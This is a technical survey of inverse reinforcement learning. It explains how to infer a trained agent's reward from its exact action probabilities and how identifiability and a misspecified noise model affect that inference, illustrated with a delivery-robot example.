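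### What one query replaces

Suppose an agent takes a certain action with probability p, and the observer wants the log-odds of that action against all the others. After n visits to the state, the standard error of the estimate is about

1/√(n p (1 − p))

For p = 0.001, reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 100,000 visits. The agent takes the action in only about a hundred of them, and those provide nearly all the information. A single query returns the probability with no sampling error. For an action with a probability of one in a million, the query replaces about 100 million visits.

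Rare actions matter because their probabilities show the large gaps between soft Q-values. If a soft-optimal agent with α = 1 takes its best action almost always and another with probability 0.001, the other action's soft Q-value is about 6.9 lower. A record of sampled actions contains few of these rare actions, so it measures large gaps badly, though it measures small ones well.

Even a queried probability is only as precise as the number format. In bfloat16, a log-probability near −20 can be off by about 0.06.

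### The rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy

A soft-optimal policy satisfies two equations, where V is the soft value:

α log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V(s)

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Substituting the second into the first and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The observer gets π from the query and may know α and the transitions, but V depends on the unknown reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that every V is consistent with the policy. For any V, defining r by the formula makes r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] equal to α log π(a|s) + V(s). The log-sum-exp of this over the actions is V(s) + α log Σ_a π(a|s), which is V(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So V solves the soft Bellman equation for r, and the resulting softmax policy is π.

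Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. The n missing numbers are the values V(s).

The delivery robot has two states in which it makes a choice, so two values are missing. (The value of the end of the episode is zero.) A soft-optimal robot with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 turns right at the junction with probability 0.71 and drives on in the corridor with probability 0.88. Three choices of V give three rewards that all produce exactly these probabilities:

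| | V = 2.25 at the junction, 2.13 in the corridor | V = 0 in both | V = 2.25 at the junction, 0 in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0 | −0.34 | 1.91 |
| Turn left to the dock | 1 | −1.25 | 1 |
| Drive to the parcel | 2 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Stop in the corridor | 0 | −2.13 | −2.13 |

The left column is the true reward. The middle column is log π, a reward that can be constructed to fit any policy. In the right column, the robot is rewarded for turning right and gets nothing for the parcel. No query can distinguish the three rewards, because they all produce the same action probabilities in this environment.

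Setting V to a constant means assuming the agent ignores the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly make this assumption.

A network's raw scores (its logits) don't supply the missing values either. *LC-ERD* (2026) treats a language model's logits as soft Q-values and derives a reward that it calls the unique one of minimal norm. But adding the same number to every logit in a state changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. The offset that becomes V is therefore a by-product of training, and picking the smallest reward is a convention that gives no evidence about what the model pursues.

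### Two discount factors or two environments

A second policy can supply the missing values if the same reward produced it under different conditions. Suppose someone trains another soft-optimal robot on the same reward with γ = 0.5. At the junction, the formula gives

log-odds of right over left = r(right) − r(left) + γ V(corridor)

Both choices in the corridor end the episode, so V(corridor) is the same for both robots. The log-odds are 0.914 for the robot with γ = 0.9 and 0.063 for the one with γ = 0.5. Subtracting removes the rewards:

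V(corridor) = (0.914 − 0.063) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 2.13

Adding this to the log-probabilities in the corridor gives 2 for the parcel and 0 for stopping, which are the true rewards. At the junction, the reward for the dock comes out 1 higher than the reward for the turn. Only this difference can be recovered, because the robot passes through the junction exactly once whatever it does, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change its policy.

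Cao and colleagues prove the general version. They write the formula for each of two environments and set the rewards equal, which gives one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknown values per state. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere. Adding such a constant never affects a soft-optimal policy in a task that never ends.

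Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define "differ enough" as a condition that a program can check. The matrix formed by stacking the equations must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. If only the discount factor differs, the actions must also have sufficiently varied effects on the next state. The delivery robot doesn't meet this condition, so the constant at the junction remains.

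Their experiments used exact soft-optimal policies, so they test the theory rather than trained agents. On a grid of 100 squares, a step to a random neighbouring square replaced the chosen move 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. Together, the policies for the two environments determined an action-dependent reward up to a constant. Two policies that differed only in their discount factor also determined the reward up to a constant.

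Some rewards can't be identified however many agents the observer queries. If an agent's actions don't affect part of the state, such as the weather, a reward for sunshine doesn't change its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that a single such variable prevents identification. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, where the firm can't influence its own productivity shocks, the matrix had rank 552, but identification requires a rank of 799. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, two policies determined the weights exactly.

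An observer often does not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues recovered a reward from four agents that faced different wind patterns in a grid. An agent trained on this reward behaved optimally under a wind pattern that none of the four had faced, even though the reward was not the true one.

Exact probabilities help most when the conditions are similar. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in either of the robot's log-odds changes the inferred value of the corridor by 1. An observer who samples actions needs about 49,000 visits to the junction to estimate either one with a standard error of 0.01.

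A more serious obstacle is that the theorems assume the agent is soft-optimal in each environment, but a trained network does not replan when its environment changes. If an experimenter alters the transitions and the network's input does not reflect the change, the network returns the same probabilities as before. The observer therefore needs either a second agent trained under different conditions or one agent trained across many environments whose differences appear in its input. Anyone who can train a second agent on the same reward usually has the reward already, so the method is most useful for agents trained across many environments.

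### When no reward fits both policies

The theorem of Cao and colleagues also allows for the case where no single reward fits the policies from both environments. The two policies then cannot both be soft-optimal for the same reward and α. A policy from a single environment can never rule out soft-optimality, because every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward.

If the rank condition holds, |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 equations are left over as checks, or 201 for the grid of 100 squares and four moves. With exact probabilities and known transitions, any disagreement beyond rounding error is real, whereas sampled actions add noise to every equation, so a small disagreement may be due to chance.

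For the delivery robot, one check is that the corridor probabilities must not depend on the discount factor. Another is that the junction log-odds must lie on a straight line in γ, which takes three discount factors to test. The table gives these log-odds for agents that pursue the true reward with three different decision rules:

| Discount factor | Soft-optimal, α = 1 | Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 |
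|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 2.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 2.94 |
| 0.3 | −0.36 | −0.40 | −2.94 |

No single reward fits the epsilon-greedy robots, because the upper two rows imply that the corridor is worth nothing and the lower two imply that it is worth 19.6. An observer who saw only the upper two rows would have found a reward that fits both and missed the inconsistency.

The Boltzmann-rational robots pass the test, although the soft-optimal model is wrong for them. The line has a slope of 2 instead of 2.13, so the observer infers a reward of 1.87 for the parcel and −0.13 for stopping. An observer who knew that stopping gives no reward would detect the mismatch, because the corridor probabilities would then require a slope of 2.13. An observer could also tell the softmax models apart by varying something for which their predictions differ, such as the number of exits from a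 room.

If the reward is assumed to depend only on the state, the model can be tested within one environment. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists if and only if a set of equations has a solution. The set has one unknown per state and usually many more equations than unknowns. The delivery robot's policy in the corridor fails this test. Driving and stopping lead to the same end, so under such a reward the robot would choose them equally often, which it does not.

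No trained network is exactly soft-optimal, so a test without sampling error will reject all of them. Measuring the size of the disagreement is more informative. An observer can find the reward that minimises the squared errors across the equations and report how far its predicted log-odds are from the queried ones. A large error doesn't by itself show that the noise model caused it.

### Recovering a reward by regression

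With only one environment, the observer has to choose V by adding an assumption about the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, use assumptions of the form

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s)

Here the observer picks a reference distribution μ over actions and specifies the average reward g under μ in every state. If μ puts all its weight on one action, then g is that action's reward, which might be zero for doing nothing. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state average to zero across actions.

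Their method then has three steps (with α = 1):

1. Obtain log π(a|s). With recorded behaviour, this means training a classifier to predict the action from the state. With a queried policy, the observer reads it off.
2. Solve Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q(s′, b)].
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

The equation in step 2 is an ordinary policy evaluation. It has no maximum or log-sum-exp, so solving it doesn't require searching for an optimal policy under each candidate reward. In a small environment it is a system of linear equations, while in a large one a network learns Q by repeated regression on recorded transitions.

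Suppose the observer knows that the delivery robot gets zero reward for turning right and for stopping, and uses these as the reference actions. In the corridor, Q is −0.13 for driving on and −2.13 for stopping. At the junction, Q is −1.25 for left and −0.34 + 0.9 × (−2.13) = −2.25 for right. Subtracting the reference action's Q from the other action's Q in each state gives rewards of 1 for the dock and 2 for the parcel.

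The answer's accuracy depends on the assumption. If the observer instead requires the rewards in each state to average zero, the same probabilities give 0.05 for the dock, −0.05 for turning right, 1 for the parcel and −1 for stopping. Both rewards produce the robot's policy. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that both also give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. But if a closed door ends half the trips into the corridor, the robot should turn left slightly more often than right under the true reward, while under the other it should turn right 60% of the time.

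*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) instead calibrates the state values using the fact that an absorbing state has a value of zero. This fact alone would not be enough for the delivery robot, because the end has a value of zero in all three columns of the earlier table.

Simulations by van der Laan and colleagues indicate roughly how much exact probabilities improve the recovered reward. Their agent was soft-optimal by construction, so the simulations don't test whether the noise model is accurate. One test had 20 actions and estimated g from a separate record of outcomes. The mean squared error of the recovered reward was 0.234 with 1,000 trajectories in that record and 0.210 with 5,000. With the true policy and the true g, it was 0.097. Extending the trend to a perfect g gives an error of roughly 0.19, so about half of that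 error probably came from estimating the policy. The remaining 0.097 came from the regression for Q, which querying the policy doesn't improve unless the observer can also solve the equation in step 2 exactly.

A policy is harder to estimate the more deterministic it is. In their error bound, the policy's contribution grows as 1/√p, where p is the smallest action probability. To keep the logarithms stable, they clipped estimated probabilities to at least 0.01, which is unnecessary when the policy can be queried for exact probabilities. Clipping raises the log-probability of an action with a true probability of 0.0001 from about −9.2 to about −4.6.

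The simulations also show why log π should not be used as the reward. With the same estimated policy, log π had a correlation of 0.37 with the true reward, while the reward recovered by the regression had a correlation of 0.72.

### Probabilities that training barely touched

All of these methods treat log π(a|s) as a measurement of value. This is reasonable in states where training has pushed the action probabilities towards their optimum, but a network outputs equally precise probabilities for states that rarely appeared in training.

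Ordinary policy-gradient updates are small for actions the policy rarely tries, as *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) derives, and for states it rarely visits, as *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) stresses. The probabilities of those actions, and the action probabilities in those states, can therefore stay near their initial values.

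Consider an agent that has separate action scores for each state, all starting equal. It faces one choice on every trip and another once in 10,000 trips, and in each choice the two actions differ in value by 10. If the total training (step size times number of updates) is 100 for the common state and 0.01 for the rare one, the log-odds are 7.6 and 0.05. The observer would conclude that the choice in the rare state matters about 150 times less. Measuring the probabilities more precisely wouldn't help, because the agent really is almost indifferent in the rare state. The observer's mistake is to infer from this indifference that the two actions differ little in reward.

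Rare actions in common states have a similar problem. Without an entropy bonus, exact gradient training eventually makes the probability of each inferior action inversely proportional to how much worse it is than the best action. An action 10 worse than the best ends up about a tenth as likely as one that is 1 worse, so the log-odds between them approach log 10 ≈ 2.3, whereas a softmax with β = 1 would give log-odds of 9.

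An entropy bonus corrects this in the long run, but the proof by Mei and colleagues that the policy converges to the soft-optimal one requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. Many agents always start in the same state, so the proof doesn't cover them.

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so its action probabilities in a rare state also depend on what it learned in other states, which can make them better or worse. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested DQN agents on a simulated version of Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in line segments. Starting the game with one segment already filled in cut an agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though it brought the level closer to completion. This starting position could never have occurred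 in training, but it was barely different from positions that had.

How far the probabilities can be trusted depends partly on how the agent explored during training. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that an agent trained to be optimal only along its best paths is likely to rely on coincidences specific to those paths. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents with more varied training data did better from new starting positions but about the same in training. Good performance on the usual path is therefore weak evidence about how an agent behaves in other states. These experiments measured returns but did not test whether rewards recovered from rarely visited states were accurate.

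Errors in rare states also affect the rewards inferred for other states, because the formula for the reward includes the value of the next state. Suppose the delivery robot's junction probabilities are correct, but training has left the probability of stopping in the corridor at 0.02 instead of 0.12. With turning right and stopping as the reference actions, whose rewards are known, the regression method gives 3.9 for the parcel and 2.6 for the dock. The dock's true value is 1, even though the robot's choices about the dock were exactly right. A reference action should therefore be one that the agent takes often, as van der Laan and colleagues also advise.

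One precaution is to leave rarely visited states out of the fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a reward as compatible if it reproduces the policy in the states the agent visits, even if it doesn't elsewhere. This gives up much of the advantage of being able to query any state. A less drastic precaution is to query several agents trained on the same reward from different random initialisations. If their log-odds in a state differ, the reward can't be the only cause of those log-odds. Agreement is weaker evidence, because agents with the same starting probabilities and training rule can share an error, as both examples with exact gradients show.

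### Interfaces that show only the top probabilities

Some interfaces to language models return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Suppose one returns 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01. The remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.01, so the log-odds of any one of them against the top token are at most −4.1 but have no lower limit. The observer can therefore bound that token's soft Q-value relative to the top token's only from above.

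The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if one token is missing from the model's list of log-probabilities, the sum has no lower bound. The observer can compute a token's log-ratio to a reference policy only if the token is on both models' lists. Sampling can be used to estimate the missing probabilities, but rare tokens require a very large number of draws.

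If the interface lets an observer add a known amount b to one token's score before the softmax, the observer can recover that token's exact original probability. The addition raises the token's log-odds by exactly b. For example, a token with a probability of one in a million rises to 0.77 when b = 15. Its log-odds are then 1.2, and subtracting 15 gives the original −13.8.

An observer who can't see the probabilities has to learn from samples. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) does this for language models trained on human feedback. It collects a trained model's outputs and fits a reward that is linear in a network's internal representation of each output. Such a method can show which outputs are common, but it gives little information about how improbable the very rare ones are.

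### Deterministic agents

For a greedy agent, a query returns a probability of 1 for one action and 0 for the rest. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the reward formula doesn't apply. Cao and colleagues note that such a policy reveals little about the reward, since it fits any reward function that is positive for the chosen action in each state and zero for the others.

An observer should first check whether the network itself is deterministic or only the rule that picks actions from its outputs. A SAC agent that acts with the mean of its Gaussian still computes the whole distribution, and a DQN agent computes Q-values that the observer can read directly.

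An observer who sees only the chosen action can still look for the point at which that action changes. Suppose a greedy delivery robot can see the probability p that the corridor door will open, and the observer knows that turning right and stopping give no reward themselves. The robot should turn right whenever 0.9 × p × (value of the parcel) exceeds the value of the dock. If it switches at p = 0.556, the parcel is worth 1/(0.9 × 0.556) = 2 times as much as the dock. Halving the interval with each query locates the switch to within 0.001 in ten queries. This method needs no noise model, but it gives only the ratio of the two rewards, not their scale, and it works only if the robot learned to respond correctly to p.

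## What a wrong noise model does to the inferred reward, and better-matched likelihoods

An observer who reads a network's exact action probabilities can still infer the wrong reward, because turning probabilities into rewards requires a noise model, which may be wrong. Some errors in that model only rescale the inferred reward, but others change how it ranks policies, sometimes including which policy ranks first.

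### Optimal policies and the ordering of policies

Skalse and Abate treat both the noise model and the agent's training as functions that turn a reward into a policy. Training turns the true reward R into the agent's policy, and the observer looks for a reward R′ that the noise model would turn into the same policy. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, so R and R′ can differ only because the noise model is wrong or because different rewards can produce the same policy.

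A noise model is robust to an error if the inferred reward R′ is equivalent to the true reward R for every possible R. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The weaker standard is enough for training a new agent to perform the task perfectly. The stricter one matters if the new agent will make mistakes or can't use the best actions, because R′ then has to rank inferior policies correctly.

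Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by at most a positive scale factor, potential shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the average unchanged.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

The Boltzmann-rational model recovers the right optimal policies if and only if the agent's most probable actions in every state are exactly the optimal ones. The model treats the most probable actions as the optimal ones for the inferred reward R′, so if they are also the optimal ones for the true reward R, both rewards have the same optimal actions in every state. It doesn't matter how much more probable the optimal actions are than the others. The theorem also requires every action to have a positive probability, but Skalse and Abate expect most algorithms to treat a zero as a small positive number.

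Recovering the ordering is much harder. The Boltzmann-rational model does so if the observer has the wrong β, but under no other error. Suppose the agent's inverse temperature is β₁ and the observer assumes β₂. The two softmaxes match only if

β₂ Q′(s, a) = β₁ Q*(s, a) + a constant for each state

Every inferred action gap is then β₁/β₂ times the true one. The constants amount to potential shaping, so the ordering of policies stays the same. If β varies between states, as *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* proposes for people, the scaling factor can differ between states too. The best actions in each state are still the best, but the ordering of policies can change.

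The soft-optimal model likewise recovers the correct ordering of policies when α is wrong, but not under any other error. The error in α may depend on the true reward in any way, so this result covers a soft-optimal agent whose α adjusts automatically during training. An observer who assumes the wrong α for such an agent infers the wrong scale for its reward but still ranks every policy correctly.

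Skalse and Abate find no simple description of the errors under which the soft-optimal model still infers a reward with the right optimal policies. Assuming Boltzmann rationality when the agent is soft-optimal, or the reverse, can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. For example, with α = 1, a soft-optimal agent prefers a room with four exits worth 0.8 to a room with one exit worth 1, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the wrong room is best.

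For the opposite mistake, suppose room A has one exit worth 1 and room B has one exit worth 1.2 and three worth 0. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 chooses B 55% of the time. An observer who assumes soft-optimality expects it to choose B more often, because the extra exits raise B's soft value to 1.84. To explain the agent's weak preference, the observer lowers the value of every path through B by 0.64. The observer then infers that the best exit in B is worth 0.56 and that A is the better room.

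The model that assumes optimal behavior tolerates no error. Rewards that rank suboptimal policies differently can have the same optimal policies, so even with the right data the model can't recover the ordering of policies, except in a task with one state and two actions.

### An epsilon-greedy agent and a PPO agent

An epsilon-greedy agent with correct Q-values passes the test for optimal policies if it splits its choices evenly between tied actions, but it fails the test for the ordering. Suppose the delivery robot has ε = 0.1, so it turns right 95% of the time and then drives on to the parcel 95% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers a Q-value gap of 2.94 in both places. If turning right and stopping give zero reward, the observer infers that the parcel is worth 2.94 and the dock is worth 0.9 × 2.94 − 2.94 = −0.29.

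Under the inferred reward, the best policy is still to turn right and drive on. But the true reward is 1 at the dock and 0 for stopping in the corridor, while the inferred reward is lower at the dock than for stopping. A new robot given this inferred reward would therefore sit in the corridor instead of charging if it couldn't reach the parcel. Changing β can't fix this, because it multiplies both inferred values by the same number.

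The idealised PPO agent can fail even the weaker test. In the example with exits worth 1.2 and 0, an agent with α = 1 usually chooses room A, so the observer infers that A is better, although the best exit is in room B. The agent prefers B when α is below about 0.44, because it finds the best exit often enough. With a typical α of 0.01, it would pass easily in this environment.

The same kind of PPO agent passes the weaker test as a delivery robot. With α = 1, it turns right 64% of the time, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers a value of 1.2 for the dock. The inferred reward still favours turning right and driving on. However, it ranks the dock above a policy that turns right and then drives on only 60% of the time, even though that policy earns 1.08 and the dock's true value is 1.

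A PPO agent can fail for a different reason if its training stops early. In the three-arm bandit, the policy favours the second-best arm for a long time, during which every softmax observer will infer that this arm is the best.

The results for an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality are therefore:

| Agent | Right optimal policies | Right ordering of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational with a different β | Always | Always |
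| Boltzmann-rational with a β that varies by state | Always | Not in general |
| Epsilon-greedy, correct Q-values, ties split evenly | Always | Not in general |
| Soft-optimal | Not in general | Not in general |
| PPO with an entropy bonus, fully trained | Not in general | Not in general |
| PPO, stopped early | Not in general | Not in general |

An epsilon-greedy agent with a real Q-network belongs with the last three rows wherever an error in the network makes it rank two actions in the wrong order.

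### When the noise model is nearly right

In these theorems, any difference counts as a failure, however small. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask instead whether a small error in the noise model leads to a small error in the reward. They measure the error in the reward with the STARC distance. To compute it, they consider all the rewards that differ from a given one only by potential shaping or shifts between next states, choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, and scale it to length 1. They do this for both rewards and halve the distance between the two scaled rewards. The STARC distance is 0 if the original rewards order all policies the same way, 1 if they order them in opposite ways, and close to 0.5 for most pairs.

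The distance limits how much an observer can lose by trusting the inferred reward. If the observer replaces a policy with another that R′ ranks at least as high, the loss under R, as a share of the range of possible returns, is at most a constant times the distance.

Skalse and Abate prove that a noise model is robust to small changes in the policy if and only if it turns very different rewards into clearly different policies. No continuous noise model does this for all rewards, and both softmax models are continuous. The simplest problem arises when rewards are weak. With two actions and β = 1, an action that is better by 0.001 has a probability of 0.50025, and one that is worse by 0.001 has a probability of 0.49975. Changing an action's probability by 0.0005 can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

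The result still holds if an observer tries to rule out weak rewards by requiring a minimum size. A large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour, so the part that does affect behaviour can still be tiny.

At the other extreme, nearly deterministic policies, which are common among trained agents, can distort the inferred reward. A Boltzmann-rational delivery robot with β = 10 turns left by mistake 0.03% of the time. Suppose some quirk of training lowers that rate to one in a billion and changes nothing else. The probability of turning right rises by only 0.0003, but the inferred value of the dock falls from 1 to −0.27, below the value of stopping. This happens because the inferred reward depends on log-odds, which can change greatly when a probability near zero changes slightly.

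This theorem doesn't cover training methods that are unaffected by the scale of the reward, such as PPO with normalised advantages. Under such a method, a very weak reward and its opposite still produce very different policies, so the method can't be continuous. Skalse and Abate prove that any continuous noise model unaffected by scale must give the same policy for every reward. An observer who modelled this kind of training exactly would therefore avoid the problem with weak rewards, but not the one with nearly deterministic policies.

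The 2024 results are more pessimistic about the discount rate and the transitions. If the observer has either of them even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one. Suppose the delivery robot is Boltzmann-rational with γ = 0.89 and β = 1, and the observer assumes γ = 0.9. These two rewards both fit its behaviour exactly under the assumed discount rate:

| | Plain reward | Reward with large payments |
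|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0 | −90 |
| Dock | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Parcel | 2 | 102 |
| Stop in the corridor | 0 | 100 |
| Value of turning right, γ = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Value of turning right, γ = 0.89 | 1.78 | 0.78 |

The plain reward function is almost correct. The other is misleading because its large rewards cancel at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.89, where they make the dock the best choice. If those rewards were larger, an even smaller error in γ would matter.

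Assuming the wrong transition probabilities similarly distorts the inferred reward if the reward can depend on where a step ends. On a slippery grid where a step to the right ends straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Without the slipping, the first reward favours moving right and the second discourages it.

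Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these failures. In the example, knowing that turning right and stopping give zero reward is enough to rule out the trap. Observers of artificial agents also have an advantage over observers of people, because they can often read the discount rate from the training settings and run the agent's own simulator.

### Experiments with biased and half-trained demonstrators

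Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they prove a negative result for continuous actions. For any set of recorded actions, a demonstrator arbitrarily close to the observer's model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They construct this demonstrator by adding narrow spikes of probability at exactly the recorded actions, and they consider it unlikely in practice.

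Their positive result covers rewards that a few numbers θ describe, such as the value of a goal. If θ′ is the observer's estimate, then

average of (θ′ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × KL(agent ‖ noise model)

The KL divergence is the average over the states the agent visits, with the noise model set to the true θ. The bound leaves out sampling error because Hong and colleagues assume the right noise model would recover θ exactly from the data.

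The constant c comes from the main assumption, strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of any action to curve downwards in θ at a rate of at least c everywhere. With unlimited data, the noise model's average log-likelihood at the true θ is below its maximum by at most the KL divergence. Because this average also curves downwards at a rate of at least c, a small gap means that the maximum is close to the true θ, which gives the bound.

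Hong and colleagues give a simple case where the assumption fails. In a 3 × 3 grid, moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of moving up falls and then rises as θ increases.

For trained agents, a bigger concern is that c can be very small. If θ is the action gap between two actions and β = 1, then c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the range of θ considered, where p is the probability of the better action. This product is 0.25 for an indifferent agent but 0.0099 for one that picks the better action 99% of the time, which makes the bound about 25 times weaker.

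An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 illustrates the bound. The inferred gap is 2.94 whether the true gap is 1 or 10, so the squared error grows thirteenfold, from 3.8 to 50. The KL divergence from a softmax with β = 1 rises only from 0.16 to 0.30. A low divergence therefore does not guarantee an accurate reward when the agent is nearly deterministic or the gaps are large.

Hong and colleagues tested the relation between the two errors in several settings. On three 8 × 4 grids, soft-optimal demonstrators could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of slipping. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and others discounted the future too heavily. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. The error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences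 went with small errors.

These demonstrators had the kind of wrong discount rate and wrong transitions that Skalse and Abate prove can be disastrous for reward inference. The results don't conflict, because the observer on the grids estimated only one number and so couldn't infer a reward function with large terms that cancel out, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorems allow every possible reward function.

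Another experiment used policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) as demonstrators in a version of the game Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some demonstrators received only a fraction of the normal training. The observer's noise model was a fully trained SAC policy. As the demonstrators' training approached the full length, both the divergence and the error in the inferred position shrank, again without sudden jumps.

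This is evidence that moderate undertraining need not ruin reward inference, but the test was easy. The demonstrators and the noise model came from the same algorithm, so they probably shared many of its quirks. A landing position is also easier to infer than a trade-off between two goals, because even a clumsy pilot usually heads roughly towards the pad. The experiment varied the demonstrator and kept the noise model fixed, so it doesn't show how much a better noise model would have helped.

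Hong and colleagues did vary the noise model in their experiment with human data. They trained a network to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander with a discrete set of actions, and used this network as the demonstrator. Its mistakes were human ones, such as crashing before the lander had moved far enough sideways. They then made a series of noise models by mixing the network's policy with a near-optimal one. The more weight a noise model gave to the network's policy, the smaller the error in the inferred reward. The error was bound to be small when the noise model matched the demonstrator exactly, so the informative result is the steady improvement before that point.

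Skalse and Abate criticise this work for measuring error by the squared distance between parameters. That distance is large when a reward is doubled, which doesn't change what it favours, and small when a weak reward is reversed, which does. This objection is serious for rewards in general but matters less for a landing position, where nearby values describe similar goals. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity should hold and assume that only one reward fits the data best.

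### Putting the noise on whole policies

If a softmax fits an agent badly, the observer needs outside knowledge of how the agent makes mistakes to find a better noise model, because the same behaviour fits more than one combination of reward and noise model. A robot that always turns right could like turning right and choose well, or dislike it and choose as badly as possible. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest combination always leaves degenerate solutions like these. For a trained agent, the training method is a natural source of the outside knowledge.

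Trained networks tend to repeat their mistakes, and *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* accounts for this by applying the noise to whole policies. It models people and adapts to each person during a single episode. It predicted people's behaviour and worked with them as well as models that imitate human data, while using far less data.

The delivery robot shows how this would affect reward inference. Suppose each deterministic policy has a probability proportional to exp(β × return), with β = 1. Under reward A (dock 1, parcel 2), turning left returns 1, turning right and driving on returns 1.8, and turning right and stopping returns 0. Counting both possible corridor choices for a robot that turns left, the probability of a policy that turns left is

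2e¹ / (2e¹ + e^1.8 + e⁰) = 0.44

Under reward B, where the parcel is worth nothing, the corresponding probability is 0.73. A left turn therefore favours B by 1.7 to 1. Because the robot's policy is deterministic, further left turns at the same junction add no evidence, and the ratio after five of them is still 1.7 to 1. The softmax that treats each turn as an independent draw gives 73 to 1. If the robot stopped learning too early and A is the true reward, the observer does far better using the distribution over policies.

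This approach is hard to compute because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. A grid of 40 squares with four moves has about 10²⁴ deterministic policies, so the observer needs a new approximation for each candidate reward. The simple formula also treats mistakes in similar states as unrelated, although a network tends to make them together. An observer could capture these correlations by using policies that networks learn.

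### Using training itself as the noise model

Inverse rational control, which Kwon and colleagues developed in 2020, trains one network across many candidate rewards and uses it as the likelihood. Hong and colleagues' noise model for Lunar Lander works in the same way:

1. The observer describes the possible rewards by a few numbers θ, such as the position of the landing pad.
2. A network learns the task with θ as an extra input, so that it can pursue any of the candidate rewards.
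3. For each candidate θ, the observer adds up the network's log-probabilities for the recorded actions.
4. The candidate with the highest total is the estimate. With a prior over θ, the same totals give a posterior.

Hong and colleagues trained their network for 600 episodes and compared 32 positions on records of 10,000 observations. The comparison takes 320,000 evaluations of a small network, which is little compute compared with training one. The network captures features of SAC that a softmax over exact Q-values would miss, such as SAC's single-peaked distribution over actions.

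Depending on a single network can also be dangerous. Suppose the observed SAC agent has settled on passing a pillar on the left, and the observer's network has settled on the right. The true reward can then lose about 32 nats of log-likelihood every time the robot passes the pillar. The observer can avoid this by training K networks from different random seeds and averaging their likelihoods for the whole record:

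P(D | R) = (1/K) Σ_k Π_t π_k(a_t | s_t, R)

The product over time is inside the sum over networks, so the observer counts a repeated choice only once, as with the distribution over whole policies. If half the networks go left, the true reward loses only log 2 = 0.69 nats in total, however often the robot passes the pillar. The true reward can still get a likelihood close to zero if the agent makes a mistake that none of the K networks makes. Mixing a small uniform probability into each network's policy helps prevent this.

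A network that learns many rewards at once may also make different mistakes from an agent that learned only one. A closer match would come from retraining with the suspected algorithm on each candidate reward separately. With small steps, one can do this exactly for a state with two actions. Starting from a 50/50 policy, training with the ordinary policy gradient gives log-odds L that satisfy

L + sinh L = Δ × ηT

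where Δ is the action gap and ηT is the step size times the number of updates. With ηT = 10, an agent has log-odds of 0.49 in a state with a gap of 0.1 and 5.2 in a state with a gap of 10. An observer who assumes a softmax infers that the second gap is 11 times the first. An observer who uses the formula recovers the correct ratio of 100.

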